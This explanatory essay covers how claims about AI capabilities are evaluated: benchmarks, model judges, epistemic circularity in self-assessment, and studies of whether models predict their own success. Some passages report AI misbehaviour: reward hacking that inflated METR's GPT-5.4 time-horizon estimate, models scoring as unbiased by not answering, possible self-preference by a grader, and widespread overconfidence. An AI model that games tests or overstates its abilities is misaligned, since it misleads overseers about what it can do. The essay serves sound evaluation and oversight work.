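# AI Systems as Evaluators of AI Capability Claims, and the Human Ground Truth They Need

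## What counts as evidence for a claim about AI capabilities?

AI capability evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Developers rely on it to decide whether to release a model, and governments use it to try to judge what harm a model could do if misused. Until a few years ago, people wrote the tests and scored the results themselves or with simple answer keys. AI models now do much of that work, and people also ask models directly what they can do.

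Suppose someone asks a current model whether models like it plan better than human experts. The model will answer fluently, but the question is too vague to have a true answer, and two models could give opposite answers based on the same facts. Planning could mean fitting sixty operations into a hospital's week or laying out two years of laboratory research. The experts could be anyone with a relevant degree or the handful of best schedulers in the country. The question also doesn't specify whether the experts may use software, how many tries the model gets, or whether "better" means on average or nearly every time.

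Planning is only one of many mental abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, divides cognition into ten faculties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) It places planning under executive functions, along with inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Making a plan for a real organisation also requires problem solving and social cognition, which the paper treats as separate faculties.

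### The parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular kind of task, under particular conditions, at a particular level of success. People can test the claim if it specifies the task, the conditions, the success criterion, the success rate and, where it compares the system with people, the comparison group. The following planning claim has all five parts, though its figures are invented. Given a week's list of sixty operations and the hospital's scheduling software, the model produces a timetable within an hour. In 80 weeks out of 100, the timetable breaks no staffing rule and leaves less theatre time idle than the one an experienced scheduler makes with the same software in the same hour.

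Test designers often don't clearly define what they are testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 tests for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. More than half of the tests used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or none at all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, addresses this problem in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside testers. It asks them to write down the definition before they run any tests, because the definition limits what they can conclude afterwards.

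Conditions are everything around the model, including its tools, time, money, and harness (the software that lets it act). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains why a report should describe them. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never finishes in a simpler harness.

A careless success criterion can make a useless system look good. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the company tested its own models for social bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias. Some models scored 0 because they were not answering the questions, but the staff took this for progress until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

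The success rate matters because a model's output varies between attempts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The higher figure is relevant to users who can check each answer and discard the failures, but users who have to act on the first answer get the lower rate.

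The comparison group needs the most explanation, but claims about "experts" usually leave it out. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and paid each of them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted every task, with the same computing and time budgets and the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The "expert baseline" for a task is the best human attempt, so a system that beats it has outperformed at least two well-prepared researchers. Burnell and colleagues, who have a different use in mind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a headline could describe beating either group as "better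 than humans".

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developer recruited them. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell what kind of expert the model has matched.

### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which evaluators can use to compare many models. Scoring a multiple-choice benchmark requires only an answer key, while scoring a coding benchmark may involve running the model's program to check whether it works.

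Every score depends on some ground truth, the verdict used to check other verdicts. It may be a mathematical proof, a measured outcome or an expert's judgement. Ground truth can itself be wrong. Anthropic found that MMLU, for years a standard test of knowledge across 57 subjects, had some questions with the wrong answer marked as correct and others with no answer. The natural ground truth for a plan is what happens when somebody carries it out. That may be slow and expensive, taking months, so evaluators often ask experts to read the plan instead.

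Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a model judge, an AI model that scores the output of AI models. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The International Network accepts model judges where a program cannot check the answer, provided evaluators compare the judge's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating draws evaluators towards abilities that machines can score easily and away from the ability they set out to measure. This is a risk in tests of planning, because a program can count the staffing rules a timetable breaks but has more difficulty judging whether the surgeons would accept it.

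Elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Too little makes a capable model look weak. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI, which cites the result, concludes that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound. Elicitation can also inflate a score. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they later use for the reported score, that score partly reflects the tuning. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field, and recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

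### Self-reports, existence proofs and verified measurements

A self-report is a claim that a model or its builders make about its capabilities without a test that could prove the claim wrong. OpenAI opens its announcement with one, calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The model's reply about planning would also be a self-report, however modest or well argued.

An existence proof is a single confirmed success, which shows that something can be done but not how often. The same announcement includes an example. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that figure to 186. The proof is public, and its validity does not depend on how many earlier attempts failed.

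A single failure is much weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks, and treats one failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. The failure may have been caused by ambiguous wording or by a program that misread the answer.

A verified measurement is a success rate or a comparison on a defined set of tasks, scored against ground truth, that others can check. Checking can change the result substantially. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, the first estimate for its model GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came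 from reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the test instead of doing the work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

Many published scores fall short of this standard because they lack statistical support. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a two-point lead may be noise. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Headline scores tend to blur the two, but a claim about planning in general is about the wider population.

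### Four strengths of claim

Capability claims come in four strengths, and stronger claims need more evidence. Claims that compare AI systems with experts need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under comparable conditions.

| Strength of claim | The claim applied to hospital scheduling | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened once | The model once made a workable timetable for a difficult week | Existence proof |
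| It happens at a given rate | The model makes a workable timetable in 80 weeks out of 100 | Verified measurement |
| It beats typical experts | Its timetables are better than those of the median working scheduler | Verified measurement with a baseline of ordinary practitioners |
| It beats the best experts | Its timetables are better than those of the best schedulers anyone can find | Verified measurement with a baseline drawn from the top of the profession |

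Self-reports are not in the right-hand column because they alone cannot support any of the four claims. Evaluators can still use them to decide what to test.

The claims are ordered by evidence, and the order has little to do with how impressive the feat is. The prime-gap claim is of the weakest kind, that something happened once, but the result was better than that of any mathematician who had worked on the bound. Conversely, a model could beat typical experts while failing most of the time, if the experts fail at the task even more often.

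Labels for human-level performance are easy to misread because they depend on which people the system is compared with. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a popular scale by Morris and colleagues that ranks a system by the share of people it outperforms, as "competent" above 50%, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99% and "superhuman" for outperforming everyone. If the comparison group is a cross-section of adults, a system could reach "virtuoso" at scheduling operations and still perform worse than every professional scheduler, because far fewer than one adult in a hundred does that job.

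Claims that an AI system matches the best people are hard to establish even with a good test. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample, but note that uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The top score reflects one person's performance on one occasion, and a larger sample would probably have included someone better. They want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

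Success at one task also doesn't show how broadly a capability claim holds. AlphaGo plans superbly in Go and has beaten the world's leading players, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does not class it as "superintelligence", a term it reserves for systems that far surpass people across virtually all domains. The claim "AI plans better than the best experts" has the same ambiguity. It may be true of Go and some kinds of scheduling but unsettled for running a hospital, and studies of planning differ widely in what systems have to plan.

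### How the assessing model relates to the system it assesses

When a model does the assessing, its relation to the assessed system affects how far anyone should trust the verdict. Four relations matter.

The planning question partly involves a model assessing itself, and so does labour researchers' practice of asking language models how far AI can perform the tasks in various jobs. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such ratings may reflect only what the model absorbed in training, and proposes giving the model documented evidence of AI capabilities first. Human annotators and two model judges assessed whether this improved the ratings.

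A model may assess another model from the same developer, which is likely to share training data and methods with it, or an unrelated model from another developer. For HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 grade the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, following what it calls the benchmark's intended procedure. If OpenAI followed that procedure for GPT-6 Astra as well, GPT-5.4 also graded its own successor, which scored 63.4% against 60.9% for the best Claude model. Astra may have given better answers, but the scores alone cannot rule out that the grader favoured a model from its own developer.

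Finally, a model may assess a system it helped to build. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls that coding model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself" and says the team used early versions to debug the training run and diagnose test results and evaluations. Anthropic disclosed a comparable use of Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's *System Card* (2026). A model that helps diagnose its own test results is assessing both itself and a system it helped to build, so these relations overlap.

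These distinctions mattered little in practice while models were poor evaluators. In 2023 Anthropic was already using models to write multiple-choice tests in minutes, where people needed days or months, and it called the arrangement an "ouroboros", after the snake that eats its own tail. People still checked every such test for accuracy. Models have since taken on other parts of the process. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model acts as a scientist, designing tasks for a "subject" model and then reporting what the subject can and cannot do. By July 2026 the International Network was describing automated evaluation, often with a model as the grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI.

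The official guidance is new and incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026 with a first draft of such practices, describes consistent methods as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guide does not cover assessments that require specialist knowledge to judge whether an AI system performs at a professional level, but a claim that a system plans better than experts needs that kind of assessment.

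## When is a model's assessment of itself circular?

Judging whether an AI system plans at a professional level takes a judge who can tell good professional plans from bad ones. If that judge is the system itself, or a close relative, many people will object that the assessment is circular. Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A verdict is only as good as the judge who gives it.
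2. The judge's competence is what is in question.
3. So the verdict cannot settle the question.

The idea dates back at least to the eighteenth century. The philosopher Thomas Reid, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way.

### Testing the premises

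The first premise is true when a model gives only a verdict. If a model reports only that its timetable for the operating theatres is sound, the hospital can judge that claim only by the model's reliability. The premise fails when the model also supplies something that others can check. GPT-6 Astra's proof about gaps between primes is valid or invalid regardless of how Astra rates it, and a program can check a timetable for violations of staffing rules.

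The second premise holds only if judging a task takes the same ability as doing it, and often it takes less. A clerk can confirm that no surgeon is booked into two theatres at once without being able to build the timetable. If people have already tested a model on timetables with known flaws and it found them, those tests have shown that it can judge timetables, even if its ability to build them is still in question. The premise is much more plausible for a two-year research plan, where seeing that the plan pursues the wrong experiments may take as much skill as designing better ones.

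The conclusion depends on whether "settle" means giving the claim some support or convincing a person who doubts it. Philosophers disagree about whether circular reasoning can support a claim, but they largely agree that it cannot convince someone who doubts it.

### Alston's track records

William Alston introduced the term "epistemic circularity" in its present sense while asking how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way, according to Alston (1986), *Epistemic Circularity*, is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, though, somebody has to look. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable. But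 anyone who uses it is already relying on perception in practice.

Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. If seeming to see a tree, with no reason for doubt, is enough to justify believing in the tree, then people can use perceptual beliefs as premises without first proving that perception is reliable. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who actually distrusts perception. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston conceded that the same argument could be made for crystal balls. If they are reliable, using a crystal ball to check their track record will show that they are. Since the argument can be made for any source, it doesn't help in choosing between sources.

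Alston's tolerance of circularity is hard to extend to AI models. He called a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source, and he thought it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. People accept circularity in those cases because they have no alternative. A language model is not basic, since proofs, measured outcomes and expert judgements can all provide evidence about it that doesn't come from the model. Gathering that evidence still relies on human perception and memory, as all human investigation does.

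### Bootstrapping

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example of what is wrong with such arguments. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has never checked whether it does. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matches the tank. After many days of this, she infers from the perfect record of matches that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping. He used it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every step Roxanne takes is reliable, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified, which seems absurd because she never checked the tank without the gauge.

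*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) shows that this kind of circularity is a problem for other theories of knowledge as well as reliabilism. Someone tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they conclude that it is red and that their vision worked. They could have predicted that verdict before seeing any cards, so Cohen concludes that the test can't confirm anything about their vision. A model's test of itself is circular in the same way if it marks a hundred of its own timetables and then uses those marks to report how many of them were right.

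Asking a model outright whether it plans well is a different procedure. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls it self-verification and illustrates it with an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. An islander who is asked whether he is a knight says yes. A knave would also say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. The answer is therefore slight evidence that the islander isn't a fool, but it doesn't help distinguish a knight from a knave.

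Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that Roxanne and Raymond make the same mistake of trusting an unverified source, whether about its own reliability or anything else. If that is right, asking a model about another developer's system has the same problem, and someone still has to test the evaluating model first.

That requirement leads to a regress. Cohen proposed in 2002 that a source can give people knowledge only if they know it is reliable. The rule blocks Roxanne's reasoning only if they must know this beforehand. But then they need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, and a third to establish that the second is, until they run out of sources. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that avoids bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Jonathan Weisberg tried to ban the reasoning directly, and Cohen replied that Weisberg's ban would let someone believe that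 a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its actual colour. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) think a blanket ban goes too far and that some fairly modest restrictions would be enough.

### Bergmann's line between benign and malignant

Michael Bergmann accepts some circularity because he thinks the alternative is scepticism. He calls circularity malignant if the person seriously doubts or questions the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. In his example of malignant circularity, a juror doubts a witness called Hank, but is satisfied on hearing that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy.

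In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy (2011) objects that the doubt makes no difference, because a trusting juror who had never doubted Hank would also learn nothing from Hank's praise of himself. In a commentary published with the paper, Delaplante and Alexander imagine Hank giving directions in the street and saying that he is not a reliable guide. Most people would then trust his directions less. This suggests that, to be consistent, they should trust them a little more if he says he is reliable.

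Probability theory supports the commentators up to a point. If a "no" would lower a listener's confidence, a "yes" must raise it, but only very slightly when nearly everyone says yes.

The disagreement matters less for AI evaluation than it seems to. People who commission a test of a model's planning have already questioned whether it can plan, so the circularity is malignant even by Bergmann's lenient standard. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about their own faculties. His defence is that people seldom have such doubts, but doubting a model's faculties is part of an evaluator's job.

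### Instruments with no standard to check them against

Scientists have faced a practical version of this problem whenever they built an instrument to measure something nobody had measured before. The sociologist Harry Collins called it the experimenters' regress. *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) summarises his argument that only good instruments can generate facts, but people can recognise an instrument as good only if it produces facts. His main case was the search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them in 1969, and other laboratories then failed to detect them. Nobody could tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect. Collins concluded that scientists escape the circle by reaching an agreement that the experiments do not determine.

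The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disputes this. He points to calibration, in which experimenters feed an instrument a surrogate signal with known properties and check whether it responds correctly. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* describes calibration, on Franklin's account, as a way to validate results independently of their interpretation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he adds that the gravitational-wave case is far from typical and quotes Collins's remark that nobody building a laser ever doubted "when one was working and when it was not".

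Evaluators can calibrate a model judge in Franklin's way by giving it timetables in which they have planted errors, such as a double-booked anaesthetist. This works for errors that people know how to plant. If a system is claimed to plan better than any expert, it may make mistakes no expert would think of, and the planted errors may then not resemble the real ones. Collins's regress is a serious worry for such a claim, but much less of one for ordinary scheduling.

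Scientists made progress in measuring temperature before they had an agreed standard. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the problem early thermometer makers faced. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.

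Regnault's test could disqualify a thermometer but could not prove one right, because all air thermometers might have erred in the same way. The argument about perception has the same limit. Alvin Goldman, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, notes that we could detect randomly unreliable eyesight because it would produce many contradictions. Cohen points out that eyesight which always showed red things as green would produce none. A model judge that changes its verdict when someone rewords the plan has failed Regnault's test, but a judge that never changes its verdict may be right or may be wrong in the same way every time.

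Chang also describes how standards improve through what he calls epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch, used touch to build crude instruments, and then trusted the instruments over touch. Something similar can happen when a model disagrees with an answer key, and people recheck the key and find that it was wrong. The model helps to correct the human judgement that served as the starting standard, but the recheck does not assume that the model is right.

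### Competence, shared error and interest

People who call a self-assessment circular may mean any of three faults, and the remedies differ.

A model's assessment of itself can be circular when the model lacks competence at the task, because a judge that cannot do a task may not see what makes one attempt better than another. Judges can sometimes recognise good work they could not produce, but they rarely can when checking the work is as hard as doing it.

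Sharing the planner's errors is a separate fault, and even a highly competent judge can have it. Suppose the planner wrongly assumes that the recovery ward has as many free beds on Friday as on Monday, and the judge, trained on much the same text, does too. The judge may catch almost every mistake other planners make and still miss this one every week.

The third is interest, meaning anything that inclines the judge towards one outcome. Examples are self-preference and a company's wish to sell its model. A judge can have such an interest without intending to deceive.

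An outside check may cure one of these faults and leave the others.

| Outside check | Competence | Shared error | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | No better until someone tests it | Reduced, if its training differs enough | Removes preference for its own output |
| A human expert with no stake | Good within the expert's skill | Reduced, though experts have common blind spots too | Removed |
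| Carrying out the plan and measuring the result | Not needed to judge the plan | Removed for whatever is measured | Removed, if people fix the measure in advance |

Conflict of interest is the easiest problem to deal with, because the solution is to use a judge who gains nothing from the answer. But that judge can still be incompetent or make the same mistake as another disinterested judge.

### What an approval is worth

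A likelihood ratio can measure how much circularity weakens a model's self-assessment as evidence. It is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

If a judge approves 90% of sound timetables and 10% of unsound ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a timetable is sound by 90/10, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the judge instead shares the planner's blind spots and approves 60% of the planner's unsound timetables, its approval multiplies the odds by only 90/60, or 1.5. Even odds then become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Testing the judge only on sound timetables would not reveal this difference, because it still approves 90% of them.

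The blind judge's rejections are more informative than its approvals. It rejects 10% of sound timetables and 40% of unsound ones, so a rejection still divides the odds that a timetable is sound by 4. A model's criticism of its own work can therefore be worth acting on even when its praise is worth little, which fits the intuition about Hank's directions.

Asking the same judge again adds little. Five approvals from separate judges, each with a ratio of 9 and independent errors, would multiply the odds by 9⁵, or about 59,000. Five approvals from the blind judge add much less because it mostly repeats the same mistakes. Suppose it approves 60% of the planner's unsound timetables because five-ninths of them have flaws it never detects and it passes 10% of the rest by chance. Repetition averages out the chance errors, but the timetables with undetected flaws pass every time. Even approval by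 majority vote over a thousand runs can multiply the odds by at most 9/5, or 1.8. One approval from a different judge, with a ratio of 9 and independent errors, would raise the blind judge's 1.5 to 13.5.

These calculations need the two approval rates, and the judge can't measure them from its own verdicts. If it approves 60 of 100 unsound timetables and then treats its verdicts as the truth, it will count those 60 as sound and find no errors. Measuring the real rate requires timetables that somebody has shown to be unsound without relying on the judge.

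### Predictions that can fail

The best reply to the circularity argument starts by identifying Roxanne's mistake. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls hers a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that nothing she is going to do could count against it. If reliabilism is true, she also knows that the exercise will justify her belief if the gauge works. Titelbaum objects that an investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has them and convincing inventions if he doesn't. Even if every story is true, the king learns nothing from them about whether the jester is a ladies' man.

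The jester's stories are equally probable either way, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The remedy is an investigation that could produce an unfavorable result. A model's assessment of itself can be part of such an investigation if it consists of predictions that someone else can check.

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 past weeks of operations that the model has never seen. The model makes a timetable for each week and forecasts, before anyone scores it, whether it will pass. People then test every timetable against the records. Of the 80 timetables the model forecast would pass, 76 do, and of the 20 it forecast would fail, 16 do. The model therefore forecast success for 76 of the 80 timetables that passed (95%) and 4 of the 20 that failed (20%). On similar weeks, a forecast of success multiplies the odds that a timetable will pass by 4.75, the ratio of those two rates. Although the model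 made the forecasts, the evidence that they are informative came from the hospital's records.

The predictions have to be ones that could easily be wrong. A forecast that at least one of the hundred timetables will pass would be correct under almost any result. A model that forecast success every week would have been right in 80 weeks out of 100, but its forecasts would have a ratio of 1 because it would also have forecast success in the 20 weeks when the timetable failed. Experiments are needed to find out how well current models make such forecasts.

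Detail helps too. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that using a witness's testimony to judge the witness's reliability can be benign if the testimony is rich and the listener uses it critically. A sceptical reader has many more chances to catch an error in a timetable that states how long each operation should take and which nurses are on duty than in a claim that the timetable is good.

A model's assessment of itself is still circular if nobody can check its predictions. If a research plan will take ten years to succeed or fail, the model's confidence in it remains a self-report until then, unless there are earlier results the model can predict.

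### When the benchmark itself is circular

An outside result breaks the circle only if it measures the ability the claim is about. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that AI benchmarks often don't, and that the field's habits hide this failure. Every benchmark rests on a theory of the ability it tests, because its designers had to decide what counts as success. Researchers take a good score as evidence of the wider ability and build systems to score well. Over time they come to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards, and progress on the benchmark then confirms the benchmark's own definition.

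Kalaitzidis distinguishes this loop from contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, the thing being measured is assumed to stay the same while the measure becomes less accurate, but in Kalaitzidis's loop the thing being measured changes too.

Kalaitzidis's remedy is a four-step audit. The auditor states the claimed capability, identifies the theory behind it, works out what that theory requires of the system and its surroundings, and checks whether the proposed test can distinguish the capability from an imitation. He applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for "autonomous learning", which they contrast with current systems that learn essentially nothing once deployed. He objects that their evaluation criteria still assume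 fixed solutions and preset measures of success. A system could meet those criteria through heavy optimisation, without the continuous feedback from its surroundings that is required by some of the theories of learning they draw on.

The audit fails any benchmark that a system can pass without the right internal mechanism. This standard is stricter than many capability claims need. It is fair when the claim is about mechanism, as "learns autonomously" arguably is. But a hospital that wants workable timetables has no reason to care how the model produces them, as long as it keeps producing them when conditions change.

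His criticism applies to planning when conditions change. A scheduling benchmark usually needs a fixed list of operations with known durations so that a program can score it. Real operating theatre schedules have to cope with surgeons falling ill and emergencies arriving during the day. If developers train on the fixed version and everyone calls the result planning, rising scores will be little evidence of how well models handle schedules that change.

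Kalaitzidis says he would be refuted if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests built from his audit. His own demonstration is a critique of a single proposal, so that comparison remains to be made. Scheduling would be a reasonable place to make it. A hospital could score several models on both kinds of test, then check which scores better predicted how well the models' timetables held up over the following months.

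## How well do models know what they can do?

Evaluators can test a model's self-report by asking the model how likely it is to complete a task and comparing its answer with the result. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022, asking whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Researchers have since extended the test to software repair and unsolved mathematics. They almost always find that models overrate themselves, though the forecasts are often still somewhat informative.

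### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be good at predicting its own success in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model passes about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of passing. Discrimination is how well it can tell the tasks it will pass from those it will fail.

Suppose two models each make timetables for 100 weeks of operations, and 80 of each model's timetables pass. The first model gives every timetable an 80% chance of passing. It is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a manager decide which weeks to check by hand. The second gives 99% to each of the 80 timetables that pass and 90% to each of the 20 that fail. Its average forecast is 97%, which is far too high, but a manager who checked every week rated below 95% would catch every failure.

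Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores a perfect 1. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Both models score about 0.16, so a manager can't use the Brier score to choose between them.

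Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. Given enough past results, the manager can scale the second model's forecasts down until they match its actual success rate. Scaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it wouldn't help with the first model.

### Forecasts before and during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on coding. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, although successive Claude models did improve. The researchers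 had to switch off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before "predicting" the result.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, and chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Correct code earned a dollar and incorrect code cost a dollar. The model could see its earlier results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even. Sonnet made money by accepting contracts only when it was more confident, although it had not become better at distinguishing tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

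In the third experiment, models made a new forecast of their success after every step of a longer software repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, on average, as the work went on, though Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at telling which attempts would succeed at the end than after the first step.

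In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model estimate the chance that the first would succeed on each of 100 harder repairs. Confidence fell during the work instead of rising. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, against a true success rate of 27%. This didn't help distinguish successful repairs from failed ones either, as the estimates for the two stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

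In the most recent test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine (10.3%), all checked with the proof checker Lean.

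Its ranking of the problems was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The ranking result rests on only nine successes, at least five of which came from two groups of linked problems, so luck could account for a good part of it. The model was clearly overconfident, though the design probably exaggerates how much. When a model picks problems because its forecasts for them are high, it disproportionately picks ones it has overrated.

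Overconfidence is nearly universal, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that strong models were underconfident on questions nobody could know the answer to. They defaulted to stating 25% confidence even though their guesses were right far more often. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

It is unclear whether people would do better on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, but they cite work by Cash and colleagues in which models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and on interpreting drawings. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school pupils on a wider set of tests. One test compared whether test-takers said they knew how to solve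 a problem with whether they solved it. The best model scored 66.8 overall and the engineers averaged 66.7, but most models fell well short of people on the tests of self-knowledge.

### Whose abilities does a self-report describe?

A model can correctly predict its own performance without knowing anything specific to itself. When it rates a problem as hard, it may be relying only on knowledge that such problems are hard for AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated these possibilities by asking twelve models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general", and comparing both sets of answers with measured behaviour on nine tests. Most of the tests concerned conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, but one measured capability across academic subjects.

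The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's measured results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Basis for the prediction | All nine tests | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
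| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models were better at judging what they can do when they saw the questions, but asking them specifically about themselves did not help. The data gave no evidence that frontier models were better at this than small ones.

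The capability column is only weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge. Mostly the same subjects are hard for different models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores was specific to one model, so there was almost nothing distinctive for a model to know about itself. Still, someone who wants to know which subjects a new model will find hardest is better off checking other models' scores before asking it.

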